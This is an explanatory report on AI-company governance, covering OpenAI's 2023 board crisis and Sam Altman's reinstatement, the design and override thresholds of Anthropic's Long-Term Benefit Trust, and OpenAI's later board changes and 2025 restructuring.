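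The alleged remark mattered because removing Toner required the votes of four of the six directors. If Brockman had sided with Altman and Sutskever, they would have had three votes, and the director cited in the remark could have supplied the fourth. Toner was protected only as long as three directors, including herself, opposed her removal.

The outside directors already had complaints of their own. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists three later complaints. That winter Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4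 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He denied profiting from it.

Sutskever approached the outside directors in the autumn. When they asked for evidence, he sent all three a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". The first accounts of the crisis had described Murati mainly as the executive who stepped in afterwards.

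Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". The memo had weaknesses that emerged only in the deposition. Sutskever relied on Murati for accounts of events involving other people and didn't check them with those people. One accusation was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, and Sutskever conceded that he didn't know if the review had taken place. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but he couldn't recall any discussion of doing so.

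### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

At noon the next day, Altman joined a video call at the board's request, and Sutskever told him he was being dismissed. Brockman was not on the call. The company announced that Brockman would step down as board chair but remain president, and he resigned within hours, according to Fortune (2023). In the public announcement, the directors said they dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Foley & Lardner, 2024), but they gave no examples. Toner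 testified in 2026 that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

Microsoft, the largest investor, had no advance warning. Nadella called the board but could not get a specific reason, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday, November 18, angry investors were pressing for Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) reported that he might be about to come back. The investors could not vote, so they had to persuade the directors to reinstate him or make the consequences of refusal worse. That day Nadella had lawyers draw up papers for a new Microsoft company that could take in OpenAI's staff. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

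Looking for a solution that did not involve Altman, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders on Saturday or Sunday about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

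OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but did not think the company was in them.

Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company, was meanwhile working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. The messages indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had no previous role at OpenAI, and said it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could make the decision look legitimate, and that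 she had never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Toner also said that Murati did not realize how much she herself was influencing events.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to the board to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Fortune (2023) reported that day that most of the staff had signed. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually did, according to Field. Murati's name came first. Nadella said publicly that OpenAI's governance would have to change because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023).

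Employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, whatever they thought of Altman. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from staff who otherwise had no market for them. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it was back on track once Altman returned, according to Foley & Lardner.

Sutskever signed the letter too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. His testimony suggests that his opinion of Altman had changed less than it seemed at the time. He stood by his criticism of Altman's conduct, but said he had feared that the dismissal would destroy OpenAI. He described supporting the reinstatement as "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt to save the company, and denied having worried about losing his shares.

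On Tuesday, Altman discussed 14 possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* recounts. By evening Altman was proposing a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. Smith thought Summers "too risky". Altman was also unhappy with the deal but wanted to save the company, and asked whether the others could accept it.

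The directors voted to reinstate Altman on those terms. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board, and Taylor and Summers joined. The new board set up an investigation of the dismissal. Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion of candidates and that OpenAI could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. OpenAI was legally free to do so because Microsoft had no vote, but at least two candidates did not advance after Microsoft executives objected.

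### Nobody could remove the majority

Investors, executives and employees had no legal power to remove D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever or Toner. Only board members could do that, and these four were the only ones left after Altman and Brockman were off the board. A court could in principle have removed a director for serious wrongdoing, but none did. Despite these protections, three of the four resigned within a week.

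After Sutskever's reversal, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had the three of four votes needed to remove anyone. They could have removed Sutskever and continued without him. If D'Angelo had also changed sides, the board would have split two against two, and neither pair could have removed the other. The next annual election would not have broken the tie, because under the 2016 bylaws a director stayed in office until the members elected a successor, and a tied vote elects nobody. Toner and McCauley could therefore have blocked a settlement for as long as they were willing to, unless a court intervened.

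The departing directors used their position to bargain, since only they could elect new directors and Altman and Microsoft therefore needed their signatures. The settlement kept Altman and Brockman off the board, kept D'Angelo on it, and led to an investigation. Altman, a director before the crisis, did not regain his seat until 2024. Secure seats thus gave the directors some say over who replaced them and on what terms, but the directors could not keep their own places without risking the company.

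In a 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyers played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this its own kind of governance failure.

### Hold or concede: a worked example

A small decision tree shows why directors might resign even when their positions are secure. The board moves first, and can hold to its decision or concede. If it holds, the employees choose whether to stay or leave. The numbers below are invented. The first column gives the value of each outcome for the mission, as the directors see it, and the second gives its value to the employees.

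| Board | Employees | Value for the mission | Value to employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | Stay under the old chief executive | 40 | 8 |
| Holds | Stay under a new chief executive | 100 | 5 |
| Holds | Leave and scatter to different employers | 30 | 2 |
| Holds | Leave together for one large company | 10 | 7 |

Suppose first that no single company will hire everyone. Employees who leave must take jobs at different companies, which is worth 2 to them, while staying is worth 5. They may threaten to leave, but they will stay if the board stands by its decision. The directors can predict this, so they stand by it and get a payoff of 100.

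Now a large company offers to hire the entire staff. Leaving together is worth 7 to them, which is more than staying, so their threat to leave is credible. Holding now gives the directors 10 and conceding gives them 40, so they concede. Toner described much the same change in her testimony, saying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats".

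In reality the directors could not be sure whether the staff would leave together if the board held. If *p* is the probability that they would, the expected value of holding is 100(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 100 − 90*p*. This is greater than 40, the value of conceding, when *p* is below two-thirds. Holding is worth 82 at a 20 percent risk of mass departure and 19 at a 90 percent risk. In general, if *W* is the value of holding successfully, *C* the value of conceding and *L* the value left after a mass departure, the board should hold when *p* is below (*W* − *C*)/(*W* − *L*).

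Protection from dismissal makes some difference. Suppose investors could vote the directors out for holding, and the directors count that prospect as a loss of 20 points. They would then hold only if 80 − 90*p* is more than 40, which means a risk below about 44 percent. With secure seats, they would hold up to a risk of about 67 percent. Tenure therefore strengthens the board when the threat is moderately believable, with a risk between about 44 and 67 percent. Above that range, the board concedes whether or not anyone can dismiss it.

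The directors' view of *L* matters more than their tenure. If they think a collapse is better for the mission than handing back control, *L* is greater than *C* and they should hold at any level of risk. Toner's reported reply to the executives implies that a board could reasonably think this. But the argument is weaker if the staff will continue the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit has no control, because the directors would then have given up their oversight without stopping the work. The merger with Anthropic might have raised *L* by giving OpenAI new leaders and researchers to replace those who left.

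Better exit terms also make conceding more sensible. If keeping one director and securing an investigation raises *C* from 40 to 55, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. So the terms Altman and Microsoft accepted on Tuesday may have made it easier for the remaining directors to leave.

The example treats the staff as one person, but some may have signed the letter from conviction and others to avoid standing out. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board gave way before anyone had to.

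### Were the staff right?

The simplest explanation for the reversal is that the employees were right and the directors corrected a mistake. Nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back, including executives who had complained about him. Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman better than anyone, also came to think reinstating him was the lesser harm. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and the nonprofit's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. Taylor, by then the nonprofit's chair, testified that Altman had been forthright with the board.

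The letter is better evidence about how the board handled the dismissal than about Altman. Its signatories complained about the board's process. Few of them can have seen Sutskever's memo, which he showed to hardly anyone, so most could not judge its accusations. The share sale also gave them a reason to sign regardless of who was right, and a high valuation doesn't show whether the chief executive misled the board about safety reviews. Murati, who had campaigned for Altman's return, testified that her problems with his management continued after he came back, according to Robertson and colleagues.

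There is also some evidence that the settlement weakened oversight of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. Nadella, asked why he had suggested mainly business leaders, said he "didn't think the challenge was safety" and that the board had needed more maturity. The employees may well have been right that the company was worth saving and still have known little about the safety oversight they were giving up.

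### Secrecy and poor preparation

A different explanation is that the directors had a reasonable case but ruined it by handling the dismissal badly. Several people on different sides agree. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience and poor legal advice. Murati said the board had not followed a process that anyone could trust. Nadella, who had an obvious interest in criticising the directors, called their conduct "amateur city".

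The directors dismissed Altman on evidence that came largely from one executive, without interviewing the people who could have confirmed it. They did not make sure that this executive would defend the decision in public. They had no permanent successor ready and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which suggests that nobody had seriously considered a mass departure. The directors explained the dismissal publicly in only one sentence, which left Altman's supporters free to offer their own explanations.

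David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission and cannot accept one who gives it unreliable information. His testimony supports the directors in principle, but it assumes the accusations against Altman were true, and the directors had done little to establish that.

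The four directors had a reason for secrecy, though, because dismissal took four of six votes and they had none to spare. An open inquiry would have given Altman time to win over one of them, which would have been enough to prevent his dismissal. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions disappear was also plausible so soon after the attempt to ease Toner out. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" during the crisis to make her bring Altman back.

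Removal protection might have helped here. If directors could lose their seats only for cause, as judged by someone neutral, Toner could have pressed her questions openly without needing her colleagues' support. But the same rule would have protected Altman and Brockman. The other four directors could not have removed them from the board by surprise, and would have had to dismiss Altman as chief executive at a meeting that both men could attend. That would have made a careless dismissal harder, but it would also have slowed a careful one and given Altman at least 48 hours to organise the staff beforehand.

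### A company that can walk away

The remaining explanation is that tenure cannot protect an overseer if the company's staff can leave and continue their work elsewhere. A factory owner who falls out with the managers usually keeps the factory, but OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a company whose main assets were its researchers, who could resign, and its technology, which Microsoft already had a licence to use. Microsoft also supplied the computers. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told the court that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to reassure customers that everything would not fall apart if OpenAI disappeared.

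Toner's testimony is the most direct evidence for this explanation, since she was one of the directors who gave way and she named Microsoft's offer as a reason. The timing also fits. On Sunday night the directors were still appointing a new chief executive and defending their decision. On Monday the staff had the offer of jobs at Microsoft, and by Tuesday evening the terms of the settlement were in place. But Sutskever also changed sides on Monday, and investors had been pressing since Saturday, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the job offer mattered. Toner also has a reason to blame Microsoft, because otherwise the blame would fall on the board's preparation.

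Employees at most companies could find other work if their chief executive were dismissed, but few threaten to quit together, so Microsoft's offer does not by itself explain the threat at OpenAI. The offer made that threat believable, while the directors' silence probably helped unite the staff against them. Better preparation by the directors could have made a difference only if it had come early. By Sunday night they had explained their reasons for dismissing Altman to Murati, and many of those reasons had started with her own complaints. She told Altman by text that they had done so, adding that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision, and a few hours later she put her name at the top of the letter.

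## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. At OpenAI, executives held three of the six seats on the board that oversaw them. Anthropic instead gave outsiders with no financial stake in the company the right to elect a growing share of its directors. The original rules applied, with some amendments, until November 2026, when Anthropic became a publicly traded company, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

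The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and before then the company asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest account of the final design. The three helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know it well but are not neutral about it.

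### Why public benefit status was not enough

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh safety against profit. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) compared copies of the certificate and found that the 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Either wording is broad enough to support almost any decision a board makes in good faith.

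In its announcement, Anthropic argued that directors' freedom to weigh other interests against profit did not give them a reason to do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. These arrangements push directors to put profit first.

Anthropic's argument rests on externalities, which are the good or bad effects of a transaction on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its decisions affect them, but the general public can't. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, from security threats to great gains in health, and that laws had not caught up. The larger these effects are, the worse a board that answers only to stockholders will serve everyone else.

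The conflict is clearest when a company decides when to release a model. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company benefits economically from having the best model on the market for longer, while more testing makes its researchers more confident that a launch is safe. Israel said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded into [launching] a model that we're not sure is safe".

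Anthropic described safety and commercial success as mostly reinforcing each other, and expected conflicts between them to be rare. It expected the Trust to intervene only in extreme cases, for example to make sure that executives tested a model for catastrophic risks or secured it against foreign governments before trying to be first to market.

### What the trustees could do

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. It had places for five voting trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A Delaware trust institution served as a sixth, administrative trustee, with a few narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law.

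The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which has almost no economic value but lets them elect and remove certain directors. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release could not block it themselves. They would have to persuade directors to act, or replace the directors they had elected with others who would.

The Trust's right to elect directors to the board, which then had five seats, grew in stages. According to a passage of the certificate that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage was to begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, two and a half years before the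 deadline.

The certificate also required the approval of at least 75 percent of the board to change the articles that protect the Trust. The table shows how the growing number of seats affected this requirement, assuming the Trust had filled every seat it could.

| Period | Seats the Trust could elect | Could the other directors reach 75% without them? |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 1 of 5 | Yes, with 4 of 5 votes (80%) |
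| From July 2024 | 2 of 5 | No, they had 3 of 5 votes (60%) |
| From November 2024 | 3 of 5 | No, they had 2 of 5 votes (40%) |

The Trust could therefore use its directors to block changes to the certificate several months before it could elect a majority. Holders of ordinary voting stock and preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the other directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them.

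The Trust's four seats gave it a four-to-three majority on the board, but a single vacancy among them could reduce that to a three-to-three tie. The chief executive had a second vote to break ties, except where the chief executive had a conflict of interest. The Trust's power therefore depended on how promptly the trustees filled empty seats.

As loops notes, earlier versions of the certificate also required either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain decisions. The Trust's directors could not have reached 61 percent on their own, since three directors out of five make 60 percent and four out of seven make 57 percent. Anthropic did not publish the separate investor agreement that listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive.

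Trustees could also ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid plainly unreasonable expense. Trustees might not know when to ask, so the certificate also required Anthropic to notify them before taking certain major actions.

The trustees got five calendar days' notice of any sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. In that time they would have had to understand the deal, agree on a response and get the board to act. The notice rule did not cover smaller transfers that could together change who controlled the company. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent to 50 percent, though he said he did not know how much this would burden Anthropic.

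### One-year terms that colleagues renew

Each trustee served for one year, far less than a federal judge or even a member of Meta's Oversight Board. Morley and colleagues explain that the term was deliberately short so that trustees' peers would reassess them often.

The other trustees elected everyone after the founding group, so a trustee answered mainly to four colleagues. No investor, employee or executive could vote on a renewal, so an Anthropic executive who wanted to remove a trustee had to persuade outsiders. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, executives had votes on whether Helen Toner stayed on the board.

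The trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views, though this requirement gave them no veto. In January 2026 Anthropic still said that the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account makes clear whether the duty also covered renewals. If it did, the chief executive would have had a formal chance to comment on every trustee every year, rather than once every ten years as under ten-year terms.

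The short term also left a minority of trustees exposed to the majority. Suppose three trustees want to avoid conflict with the company and two want to replace a director. If a simple majority elects trustees, the three can decline to renew the other two as their terms expire, without showing misconduct or giving a reason, and both will be gone within 12 months. With longer terms, the two would have time to make their case and perhaps win over a colleague. The same power is also useful, because it lets trustees drop someone who has stopped doing the work or has grown too close to the company.

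The rules therefore protected the trustees as a group from outsiders much better than they protected any one trustee from the others. They also made pressure hard to detect, because a trustee who has lost colleagues' support can leave at the end of the year just as one who is tired of the job would, with no dismissal on record.

Anthropic chose trustees by itself only once, when its board picked the first five after a year-long search. Those trustees would choose their successors, so that choice could shape the Trust long after the first group had left. It may have been a good choice, but a body that selects its own members has no regular way to correct a bad one.

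Both early accounts omit several protections that matter for judges. Neither lists grounds for removing a trustee mid-term or explains what happens if the trustees fail to elect anyone when a term expires. They also omit what Anthropic paid the trustees and who could change the amount.

### Three ways to change the Trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and Anthropic all allowed major changes by the same three routes:

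- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone.

The option of going through the directors presumably ended because the trustees would otherwise have been seeking agreement from people they had chosen. The stockholders could override the trustees because they had the power to act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not give the figures.

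Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and quoted the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change if three separate groups each approved it, or if all the voting stock except the Trust's own Class T shares approved it in a single count. Both routes became harder in November 2025, one year after the Trust gained its right to a majority.

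| Whose votes count | Approval needed before November 2025 | Holding that could block | Approval needed from November 2025 | Holding that could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 50% | 75% | Just over 25% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 round | More than 50% | 50% | 50% | Just over 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 50% | 75% | Just over 25% |
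| Or, instead of the three groups: all voting stock together | 75% | Just over 25% | 85% | Just over 15% |

For a year, the Trust had the right to elect most of the board while stockholders could still use the lower thresholds. If the trustees had wanted to do something stockholders strongly opposed, they would have been safer waiting until November 2025.

### How large a holding could block an override?

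With a threshold of 85 percent, a holder with more than 15 percent of all the votes could defeat a single count alone. The thresholds applied to all outstanding stock, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. If holders cast only 90 percent of the votes, more than 94 percent of the votes cast would have had to be in favor to reach 85 percent.

But a holder who defeated the single count did not necessarily stop the override, because the three groups could still approve it. In a hypothetical company with 100 votes, for example, founders hold 20, employees and other owners of common stock hold 20, Series A investors hold 10, and other investors with voting preferred stock hold 50.

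The employees and other common stockholders oppose the change. From November 2025 their 20 votes are enough to block it in the single count, since the other 80 fall short of 85 percent. But they have no vote in the three groups, where the change needs 15 of the founders' 20 votes, 5 of the 10 Series A votes and 37.5 of the remaining 50. That adds up to 57.5 of the 100 votes, far below the headline 85 percent. Under the earlier rules, a minority of just over 40 votes could have ended the Trust's powers.

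The real holdings were not public, so Anthropic's figures may have been quite different, but the example shows why the 75 and 85 percent thresholds are a poor summary of how secure the Trust was. The lower total also required the founders' support, which investors might have found hard to get. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to seven co-founders. If the seven held equal amounts of the founders' stock, then from November 2025 any two of them could have blocked the groups' approval, while four would have been needed before that.

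Investors who disliked the Trust would thus have needed the support of either most of the founders or nearly everyone else, and founders who disliked it would have needed the support of the investors. The trustees were most exposed in a dispute that put founders and investors on the same side, as at OpenAI in November 2023. A rule that relies mainly on founders to defend the Trust also works less well if the trustees are worried about the founders' own conduct.

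### Did the override sit in the certificate at all?

The certificate's 75 percent board vote seemed to give the Trust a second defence. AI Lab Watch reads it to mean that stockholders who reached the threshold would also have needed the board's approval, which the Trust's directors could refuse. This reading is hard to reconcile with an override that works without the trustees' consent, unless the stockholders had some other way to use the override.

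loops, writing shortly before the listing about a version of the certificate that Anthropic had amended in September 2026, found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. They could turn the Class T stock into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar rule in the earlier version. He thought it implied that Anthropic could never disempower the Trust as long as the Class T stock existed, called this reading "crazy", and suspected that he had misunderstood the document.

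The two readings differ on how the certificate worked, but both suggest that the override is in the Trust Agreement. This matters because the certificate protects whoever controls the Class T stock. If stockholders could change the Trust Agreement to replace the trustees, the new trustees would control the same stock and have all the same protections under the certificate. They could then elect friendlier directors or consent to giving up the stock altogether.

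### Who could take the trustees to court

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue neglectful trustees, Delaware law lets the trust agreement name others who can enforce it. Anthropic's agreement named the company and groups of stockholders that had held a minimum percentage of its equity for a minimum time. Morley and colleagues do not give either figure.

Stein-Perlman at first suspected that this was a loophole that could let stockholders control the Trust. He later wrote, in a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this, but it is probably right, because the right to enforce an agreement does not include the right to change it.

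The trustees had more reason to worry about a lawsuit for doing too much about safety than for doing too little. They had to make sure that Anthropic balanced stockholders' returns against its public purpose. If they sacrificed too much profit, stockholders could sue and argue that the trustees had ignored their returns. If they were too timid about safety, the harm would fall mostly on the public, and neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mention any way for the public to sue. A stockholder who cared about safety could sue, but only with a large enough holding.

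### The argument that the Trust was powerless

Stein-Perlman set out his doubts in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* before he had the certificate. His argument starts from the undisputed fact, which Anthropic had disclosed, that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

Stein-Perlman then argued that the necessary supermajority might be easy to reach, because Anthropic had published no thresholds and a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold a large fraction of the shares. Later disclosures weakened this premise considerably. The certificate set the thresholds high, at least for a single count, and Israel said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. Holders of the Series B stock, much of which originally went to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, didn't own any either. After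 trying to work out who held the rest, Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable.

Trustees who know that stockholders can take away their powers may avoid doing anything stockholders dislike, even if no one ever votes to override them. A safety committee has the same problem if it never delays a release because the chief executive can replace it. How much this matters depends on how likely an override is. A U.S. president's veto is a real power even though two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override it, but it has little effect when the opposing party holds that many seats and votes together. Similarly, the Trust could have been quite free to act when founders and investors disagreed, but almost powerless when they were united against it.

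Stein-Perlman also suspected that Anthropic kept the terms private because they would look bad, since the company knew them and could have published them with little difficulty. This is the weakest part of his argument, because companies often keep agreements with investors private, whatever is in them. When he read the certificate, he found no major problems and called this "a small positive update". But his main demand was for the Trust Agreement, which he still had not seen.

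From this he concluded that the public information was "consistent with the Trust being quite subordinate to stockholders". This claim is about what outsiders could know and is more modest than the essay's title. He accepted that some other group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and did not argue that the trustees should have unlimited power.

### An experiment with a safeguard

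Anthropic had defended the override in its original announcement, before Stein-Perlman wrote. It called the Trust an experiment and argued that people rarely get a new institution right the first time. The company wanted the structure to be hard to evade when the stakes were high, but still possible for stockholders to repair if it failed. The rising thresholds were a compromise between these aims. Anthropic expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience, and it expected the consequences of weakening the Trust to grow.

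There is a serious case for some check on the trustees, because people who choose their own successors and elect most of a company's directors could do great damage if they were incompetent or captured by a faction. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner accused the chair of misconduct but could not remove her under the original agreement without her fellow directors' support. Investors may also refuse to put billions of dollars into a company if nobody can correct the people who control it. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but does not regard the conflict between mission and money as solved. A supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement.

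But the override was much broader than this defence requires. Stockholders with enough votes could use it without showing that the trustees had broken a rule or that the experiment had failed by any measure agreed beforehand. A trustee who blocked a dangerous release would have had no more protection than one who abused the position. Anthropic could have addressed misconduct by letting a court or an arbitrator remove trustees for cause, and design mistakes by letting the override expire after a trial period instead of only making it harder to use.

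Calling the Trust an experiment also does not explain why outsiders could not read its rules. Morley and colleagues had helped write the thresholds, holding periods and limits on information that they described, but they gave no numbers for any of them. Outsiders learned the voting thresholds and the dates on which the Trust gained seats from the certificate, which was available only because Delaware keeps such documents and Stein-Perlman asked for a copy.

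Just before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the Trust as opaque. About two weeks earlier, loops had said that Anthropic should publish two documents. The first was the Trust Agreement, which would show how stockholders could use the override and whether trustees could lose their seats mid-term. The second was a Voting Agreement that the Trust appeared to have joined, and that might have required it to choose directors in particular ways. If it did, the trustees might not have been free to choose directors, even if their own posts were completely secure.

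## OpenAI's new board and the 2025 agreements with state attorneys general

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board when Sam Altman returned in November 2023, took charge of the promised investigation into his dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced on December 8. Over the next three months the firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

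### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately in public and had not expected to destabilise the company. But the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. The lawyers found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

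The summary does not answer the harder question of whether Altman's conduct gave the directors good grounds to dismiss him. Few people had argued that they were obliged to do so. Their decision was lawful either way because they needed no grounds, but under a for-cause rule, whether they had good grounds would have been the central question.

The finding on safety also needs careful reading, because one of the old directors' complaints was that Altman had misinformed them about which GPT-4 enhancements had passed a safety review. Directors need to be able to trust such information to oversee safety well, even if no particular product alarms them.

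Taylor and Summers had played no part in the dismissal, but Altman had proposed both of them for the board. After reading the findings, they recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman. The board, made up of the two of them and Adam D'Angelo, expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his seat.

The board elected three other directors at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI emphasised their experience leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. As before, only sitting directors had a vote. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee to look after the mission.

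### A safety committee without the chief executive

In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee and made Altman a member, so the chief executive was helping to check his own company's decisions. Altman left the committee in September, and it continued under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

The directors set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites. Altman was a director again by then, so he must have signed it. OpenAI has not published the consent, and outsiders know it mainly from passages that state officials quoted.

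### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would keep a large stake and spend its money on areas such as health care and education. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that investors were part of the reason, because SoftBank had made new funding conditional on an end to the cap on profits.

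The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they are meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened the review in October 2024. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

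In early May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It continued to defend the rest of the plan and told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

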